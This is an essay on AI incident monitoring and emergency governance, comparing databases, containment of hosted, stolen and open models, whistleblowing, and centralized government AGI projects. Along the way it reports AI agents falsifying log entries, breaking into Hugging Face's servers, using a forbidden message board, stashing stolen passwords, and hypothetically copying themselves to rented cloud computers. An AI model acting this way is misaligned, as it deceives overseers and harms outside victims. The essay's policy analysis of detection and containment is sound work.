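Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year. If AI use then doubles and the share of incidents reported rises from 50% to 60%, the database will record 240 the next year, even though AI is no more dangerous per use. Mengesha and colleagues borrow a method from epidemiology: they estimate use and harm separately and compare how fast each is growing. If the highest plausible value for either is more than 100 times the lowest, they give no answer.

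A test of the method used conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. One database yielded two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase probably came from three entries that each covered many users, including one based on a statement by OpenAI. A single company's decision to publish can therefore obscure any real change in the number of cases.

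Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared a news-based database with a more complete record, the collision reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California must file within ten days of every collision. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, though California recorded at least one collision every month.

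Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, much as health agencies do in an epidemic. The phases run from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to incidents that are rare and under control. The two records gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who know the industry could still use the database well, and they used it themselves to identify the main changes in California's robotaxi traffic. But they already knew how events had turned out, so this is a weak test.

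Three other kinds of evidence could partly substitute for a death register. Preserved logs are the most detailed, but the developer controls them, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records it studied. To guard against later tampering, a developer could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone edits it. The fingerprint would not reveal an entry that was false from the start.

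Victims' records are the closest equivalent to a death register, because organisations keep them for their own purposes and the developer cannot edit them. These records helped link OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack. But they are useful only if somebody reads them, and neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

Outside auditors could look for what a developer has missed, but they would need to search all of its records, because serious incidents are too rare to find by sampling. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in 141,006 records, or about one per 47,000. At that rate, an auditor would have to read about 141,000 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding one.

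### Hosted, stolen and released models

A developer can switch off an AI model that runs only on its own computers, which makes such a model easier to contain than a virus. This advantage disappears once someone else has the model's weights.

| | Hosted model | Stolen weights | Openly released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | The developer | The developer and the thief | Anyone who has downloaded it |
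| What the developer's shutdown achieves | Ends the danger, if the developer finds every copy | Nothing against the thief's copy | Nothing against downloaded copies |
| Who else could act | The data centre's owner | Whoever hosts the thief's computers, or that country's government | Websites and cloud companies, for the copies they carry |

A hosted model can also escape. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers. A government would need to know who would detect this, which agency was responsible, and what law allowed it to make the cloud company shut the model down.

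*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines three emergencies the American government could face, including the theft of a model's weights. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online about a week after the company began sharing them with researchers, and Meta could not recall them.

A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without taking its weights, by training a new model on the original's answers. This method is called distillation, and shutting down the original would not affect the new model. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six companies based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

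Abraham and colleagues compare self-driving cars with deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended all its self-driving tests, and regulators knew which company to contact. Deepfake software had no such owner, and people had copied it thousands of times on GitHub, a code-sharing site, before any authority took charge. The estimated risk rose sharply in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the study.

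Deepfake risk fell after TikTok introduced a rule in August 2020, while later laws and international declarations had no clear benefit. This suggests that the companies that spread a harmful tool may be easier to reach than its users. The evidence is weak because it comes from the same news-based database that performed so badly on cars.

Open release also helps defenders, because nobody can withdraw a model that they rely on in an emergency, as Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2.

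### When deliberation is too slow

The time available for a decision depends on how fast the harm grows and how much growth people can accept:

time available = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable growth)

Infections in Washington state doubled about every 3.4 days in early 2020. If officials could accept a tenfold increase, which is 3.3 doublings, they had 11 days to decide. If a model copied itself and the number of copies doubled every hour, officials would have 3.3 hours.

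Even the Wuhan lockdown, one of the fastest steps in China's response to COVID-19, took longer to approve and carry out than OpenAI's agents took to spread through Hugging Face's servers. No form of government can deliberate reliably at that speed, so whoever is in charge has to decide on the first response in advance.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes two kinds of plan. If control is lost by accident, for example because many AI agents interact too fast for people to supervise, automatic circuit breakers should cut the connections between them, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a model is deliberately resisting control, officials should escalate in steps and authorise each one. The later steps could include shutting down networks or power stations, which would itself hurt many people. Officials should not restore service until they have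 removed the model, because it could spread again, as a virus can when a lockdown ends too early.

In the first hours, though, nobody may know which kind of incident it is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior American security officials facing a huge cyberattack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and they wanted a detailed plan before any real crisis. The automatic first step should therefore make sense whoever is responsible. For example, officials could isolate the affected computers and save their logs, and leave any retaliation until after an investigation.

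The one-hour doubling time is invented, and none of the incidents disclosed in 2026 is known to have grown like that. Most of the delay in those cases, weeks or months, came before anyone recognised the problem. Independent bodies had plenty of time to help with detection, disclosure and course correction, even where they would have been too slow to stop an attack.

### Companies and local governments

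An engineer who reports a problem may delay a product or embarrass a manager, as a doctor in Wuhan could embarrass city officials. A well-documented example from outside AI is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching in the cold. After NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the people who made the final decision to launch never learned of the original advice.

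AI companies have similar incentives. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues argue that a company with duties to its shareholders cannot afford to stop alone, and note that Anthropic now makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the policy's highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the policy is voluntary, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Staff who report that a model has reached that level would also be asking their employer to stop its own work.

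A company has less power over its staff than a Chinese city has over its doctors, and its staff can leave for a competitor. But outsiders have no general right to see what happens inside a company, and employees usually sign confidentiality agreements. Somani and colleagues recommend official disclosure channels and legal protection for whistleblowers. Bad news can also get lost without anyone suppressing it, as apparently happened with OpenAI's early warnings. There are too few public cases to show how often bad news is suppressed or lost.

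The statistical comparisons between countries carry over much less well. They measured how national governments behaved, while most known AI incidents began inside companies. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of recognising it, while Google said nothing publicly about its model's intrusions for about seven weeks, until a newspaper asked. Both companies are American, so the form of government cannot explain the difference. The form of government matters more for conditions outside the company, such as whether victims can speak publicly and newspapers can question the company.

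### Planning for an emergency nobody has seen

Experience with one danger can leave a government poorly prepared for the next. Britain put an influenza pandemic at the top of its national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* makes a similar point about SARS, and warns that lessons from today's AI may not apply to more advanced systems.

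Mengesha, Collins and colleagues therefore suggest planning for the abilities a government would need in many different crises, without predicting which one will come. They collected 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons or cyberattacks. They varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm and how many people had access to the AI, to avoid choosing only familiar scenarios.

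They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing computing power. For each scenario, they asked whether each capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects.

The team has so far rated only 13 capabilities. All but one generally needed to be prepared in advance, and some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them, so gaps would be very damaging. If a government needed 12 capabilities and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 would work is only 28%. The ratings are preliminary because the team made them itself and at most two people rated each capability.

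Coordination was useful in the most scenarios, so Mengesha, Collins and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking its links with developers and foreign regulators beforehand. This would centralize coordination without giving one body control of every source of information. Governments often take such steps too late. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) notes that lasting international rules usually follow a disaster, as agreement on nuclear safety followed the 1986 Chernobyl explosion.

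## Whether a single government-run AI project would respond better

Some people want governments to go beyond regulating AI companies and put the most advanced development into one project. The same organisation would then build the models, monitor them and decide when to stop them.

### Who wants a single project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether such a project should exist but explains how a president might create one. The Defense Production Act allows the government to control the supply of essential goods and compel companies to accept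 defence contracts. The government might use these powers to take over the computing capacity that rivals need, without buying any AI company. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

Others want public ownership for different reasons. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that Donald Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both shown interest in partial government ownership. But buying shares in several companies would not merge them, so developer concentration would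 stay the same.

The idea also has opponents. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects both central management and state ownership. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray.

A second proposal would merge all Western AI development, which in practice is mostly American, into one project. Its supporters hope to end the race between Western companies and make models harder to steal. The most detailed analysis is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but is very uncertain about this.

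The third proposal, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, is modelled on Intelsat, which governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. The main aims are to stop any one country from controlling AI far more capable than people, and to allow pauses of a few months at a critical time.

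Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that, if progress became fast enough, the first AGI project could end up more powerful than any existing government. This makes it more desirable for several democracies to run the project together, under rules that expire. The treaty's author has become more hesitant about it since the first draft, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make models behave as intended.

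### The advantages in an emergency

A single project would be easier to watch. A government with 20 qualified inspectors could place all of them there, instead of four at each of five companies. The project would also have one set of incident records. When Irregular's faulty test set-up let several developers' models onto the internet, the companies disclosed the problem separately over seven weeks. A single project could have searched all its records at once.

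A government project would also lose less by stopping. A company that pauses may lose customers and staff to a rival that continues, so it has a reason to set its danger thresholds high. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project could use one set of thresholds without this worry. Forethought expects a smaller benefit, because regulation could also restrain competing companies, and teams within one project might still race each other. China would also remain a competitor, and if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to defend a pause.

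The project could also use the state's security services and communications. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report's finding that, without official help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing a model. The report also describes CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By comparison, OpenAI's notice about Medicare took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office.

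Critics of the Forethought analysis also argued that a single project would make a disaster less likely, because every independent project is another chance to build a disastrous model. If each of five projects has a 5% chance of building one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project. The gap shrinks if the five use similar methods, because they will tend to succeed or fail together. It also shrinks if the single project uses its larger budget to train more models. But if one bad model could do irreparable harm, preventing it matters more than responding well afterwards.

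At least one secretive government programme has a good safety record. One office has overseen the US Navy's nuclear reactors since the late 1940s, and the navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident. However, reactor physics is far better understood than the behaviour of advanced AI.

### Secrecy, pride and shared flaws

An employee who reveals a break-out may lose their job if they work at a company, but could go to prison if they work on a secret government project. The project's managers might also need permission to release classified information before they could warn a victim. Lawsuits would reveal less than they would against a company, because American law protects many official decisions from claims for damages and lets the government ask a judge to exclude secret evidence.

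Officials would also have more to lose by admitting a failure. A regulator can criticise a company without criticising itself, but a president who had staked the country's security on one project could not criticise that project without criticising their own decision. In Wuhan, officials responsible for the city's reputation also controlled its disease reports. Forethought similarly argues that with fewer projects, each will work more closely with the government and be less independent of it.

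A government project would have fewer authorities above it than a private one. Forethought notes that a government can forcibly take over a company that becomes too powerful, but this does not constrain the government's own project. In the United States, the Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal operations, so California's reporting law might not apply to a federal project.

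Forethought also warns that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose malpractice. The most worrying case is a model with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group. A rival laboratory might detect the loyalty by testing the model, and would gain from publishing the result.

The incidents of 2026 support only part of this argument. Rival laboratories didn't discover any of the known break-ins, because they can't see one another's internal tests. But after OpenAI disclosed its case, Anthropic's search helped show how widespread the problem was.

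A single project might also use the same flawed method in every model. Soviet nuclear plants had a similar problem. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power of a widely used type of reactor. The designers told other plants, but did not promptly fix the flaw or make sure operators understood the danger. The flaw contributed to the Chernobyl explosion three years later.

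A government can reduce this risk without giving up public control. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two still review each other's work. An AI project could likewise have two laboratories with separate staff, computers and methods. The laboratories would be a much better check on technical mistakes than on political ones, because both would answer to the same president.

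Some critics pointed out that Forethought's conclusion depends partly on a low estimate, under 10%, of the chance that AI with the wrong aims causes an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely will worry less about who holds power and more about how many chances there are for an accident. Other critics argued that if there are several projects, thieves need only break into the least secure one. One concern about a single project is that it would depend heavily on the competence of whoever the president chose to lead it. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

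### Safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features of a good national project. Five of these features are relevant to how the project would respond to an incident.

| Feature | How it would work | What it should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability | Detection and notice to the government |
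| Pause protocols | Technical staff or the president can stop a training run | Containment |
| Board oversight | Experts with legal authority from Congress approve risky steps | Course correction |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Detection and course correction |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists prepare plans for theft, foreign threats and attempts to seize power inside the project | Coordination with other governments |

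The other two are research on ways to verify international agreements and limits on how much of the project's own research AI may do.

The pause protocol is the most useful for a fast incident. A junior engineer who feared imminent danger would tell a designated colleague, who would stop the run. This colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk them out of stopping. The engineer would justify the pause to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. The technical team would have to present evidence that continuing was safe before the run could restart.

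Toyota has long used a similar rule, which lets anyone on a production line stop it by pulling a cord. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power in an AI project and suggests requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

The president could also order a halt, but the order would have to go through someone on site because the data centres would be air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks. The air gap would make a model harder to halt from Washington but also less likely to escape.

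For slower disputes, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a procedure like the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews an employee's technical objection. The employee would remain anonymous, could speak through a representative, and could appeal. The objection would need some power to affect the decision. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but their advice was not binding. Many other scientists objected in a report and a petition to using the bomb on Japan, but the decision did not change.

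Legal protection for dissenters is incomplete. It is unclear whether American whistleblower law covers people who use such internal channels. Contractors are protected if they report a "substantial and specific danger", but an engineer may not be able to prove that a strange pattern in a model's logs meets this standard. One remedy would be to protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

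Most of these channels end inside the government. An inspector general, who audits a federal agency, could report to Congress, and the public might later see a redacted version. The plan gives victims no right to a prompt warning. Inspectors are also vulnerable to dismissal by the president. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. A board with fixed terms and its own legal authority might be harder to remove, but inspectors need the right to contact outsiders directly in order to protect them.

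### Rerunning the July 2026 incident

A thought experiment can separate the effect of the institutions from the effect of the technology. Suppose that an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion happens under three arrangements, with these assumptions:

- The models, tests and security flaws are the same each time. Staff see agents using a forbidden message board two weeks before the agents attack an outside company.
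- The victim notices after two days, expels the agents and announces the attack. The government cannot stop it from publishing.
- Staff are equally skilled everywhere, and every developer has an accurate list of where its models are running.
- In the secret project, staff may speak only to their superiors. One official can halt every test, but only the president can approve disclosure.
- In the inspected project, independent inspectors keep their own copy of the logs. They can pause a test and warn a victim without permission, but need approval to tell the public.
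- In the third arrangement, several companies must report break-outs and near misses to a regulator within 72 hours. The regulator can order a halt, and both companies and victims can publish what they know.

The table gives the likely change from what happened in July.

| | Secret project | Inspected project | Several regulated companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag at the developer | Similar or longer | Shorter | Shorter |
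| Notification lag to the victim | Much longer | Similar | Similar |
| Containment lag | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter |
| Disclosure lag | Much longer | Longer | Similar |
| Course correction | Uncertain | Faster | Faster |

Detection improves most where someone must explain the message board to an outsider, because even a puzzled regulator or inspector would ask what the agents were doing. In a secret project, need-to-know rules could keep the security team and the safety researchers from combining their evidence, though strict internal reporting could prevent this.

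All three arrangements shorten containment, mostly because they are assumed to have accurate lists, which OpenAI lacked in July. A single commander would speed up containment further mainly if some managers resisted.

The secret project does worst at warning the victim. Its leaders would recognise their own agents in the victim's announcement, but calling the victim would reveal what their models could do. Staying silent would not prolong the attack, because the victim has already expelled the agents. But the victim might not learn what OpenAI found in July, that the agents had stored the victim's passwords on an outside service.

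A government project probably would not keep an incident secret forever. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, and a victim of a government project might find a similar clue. The victim, rather than the developer, could then disclose the incident publicly after weeks or months.

Course correction is hardest to predict in the secret project. With only one domestic developer, a single repair might fix the problem nationwide. But leaders who never had to explain the incident could repair the network and resume the tests, as OpenAI did on 7 July. Developers abroad would learn nothing from the incident.

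The most doubtful assumption is that the agents reach the internet. If the project's computers were air-gapped, the attack on an outside company might never happen. This is an advantage of a government project, although companies can isolate their models too, as OpenAI has begun to do.

### When the harm stays inside

If the agents secretly altered the training of the project's next model instead of attacking another company, there would be no outside victim to raise the alarm.

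Suppose that, in any given week, the developer's staff have a 20% chance of recognising the problem and an outside victim, if there is one, has a 50% chance. Inspectors at the single project have a 20% chance. The regulator has only 10% because it divides its experts among several companies. If everyone judges independently, the chance that at least one person notices in a week is:

p = 1 − (chance that staff miss it × chance that overseers miss it × chance that a victim misses it)

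The average wait is 1/p weeks. For the secret project with an outside victim, p is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5), or 60%, so the wait averages 1.7 weeks.

| | With an outside victim | Harm stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Secret project | 1.7 weeks | 5.0 weeks |
| Inspected project | 1.5 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Several regulated companies | 1.6 weeks | 3.6 weeks |

The probabilities are invented, but they show how much the result depends on whether the victim is watchful. The three arrangements hardly differ with a watchful victim, but without one the secret project takes nearly twice as long as the inspected one. The victim in the July incident was unusually capable, so that incident makes independent inspection look less valuable than it would be for a hidden fault.

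In this example, the inspected project also has a shorter average wait than the regulated companies, because its inspectors work in one place. This advantage depends on what the inspectors can see. If the project gave them summaries instead of logs, and this left them only a 5% chance of finding the problem each week, the project's average wait would rise to 4.2 weeks. If fear of punishment halved the chance that staff in the secret project would recognise and report the problem, its average wait would double to ten weeks.

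Having several companies does little to reveal a fault inside one of them, but once someone discloses the fault, customers can switch to a company that doesn't have it.

### One body to halt, many to raise the alarm

One organisation can detect a danger and another can halt it. Several American proposals would divide these jobs for AI, much as Taiwan did for epidemics.

California's governor published recommendations on 18 November 2026 that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incident, prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and undergo independent testing throughout training and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on these ideas from January, according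 to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Both it and Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, which would give victims a reason to investigate.

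A weakness of SAFE's timetable is that the commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary could stop a model but would lack the evaluators who could say when to do so.

Forethought suggests two further mixed arrangements. A central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies that adapt and sell them. The companies would restore some outside scrutiny, but they might miss faults that appeared only during the central training. Alternatively, several companies could build models but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. This would keep more independent observers, though it would not help with an incident involving a model the body had already approved.

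A power to halt a project can also be used needlessly. The international proposal would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If each country could act alone and independently had a 5% chance of doing so needlessly in a given year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be 37%. Requiring any two countries to agree would cut it to about 7%, but would also delay a justified shutdown. According to the proposal, the United States would probably not accept such switches. Without them, the other countries would find it hard to overrule the United States, which would have 52% of the votes, because most decisions would need only a simple majority.

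The cost of a false alarm depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose a halt costs $20 million a day and might prevent $2 billion of harm. A one-day halt is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the danger is real and the halt would prevent it. A 90-day halt costs $1.8 billion, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is more than 90%. This is a reason to let one official stop a model for a day on weak evidence, but require a board or court to approve any extension.

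Officials could also dispute who has authority. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, so California and the commerce secretary might reach opposite decisions about the same model. The July bill on shutdown orders would add a third authority, the Department of Homeland Security. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that a law can authorise a shutdown without settling what evidence justifies it, who may act, or whether the procedure works. Regular drills would expose some of these gaps. Congress could close the most urgent one by making any authorised halt binding until a court or a named board lifts it.

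An official might also use the power for political ends. The American defence department clashed with Anthropic in early 2026 over military uses of AI, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Hashim and colleagues call the current executive branch "capricious" and think states are more likely to act quickly and decisively. A president with an emergency power could threaten to halt a company that refused a military contract, or leave a favoured company's dangerous model running. Requiring published reasons and quick court review would make it harder to use the threat of a halt this way. Favouritism is harder to prevent, because a court usually has no order to review when an official does nothing. A state with its own power to halt a model could step in, but only if employees, inspectors and victims were free to tell it about the danger.
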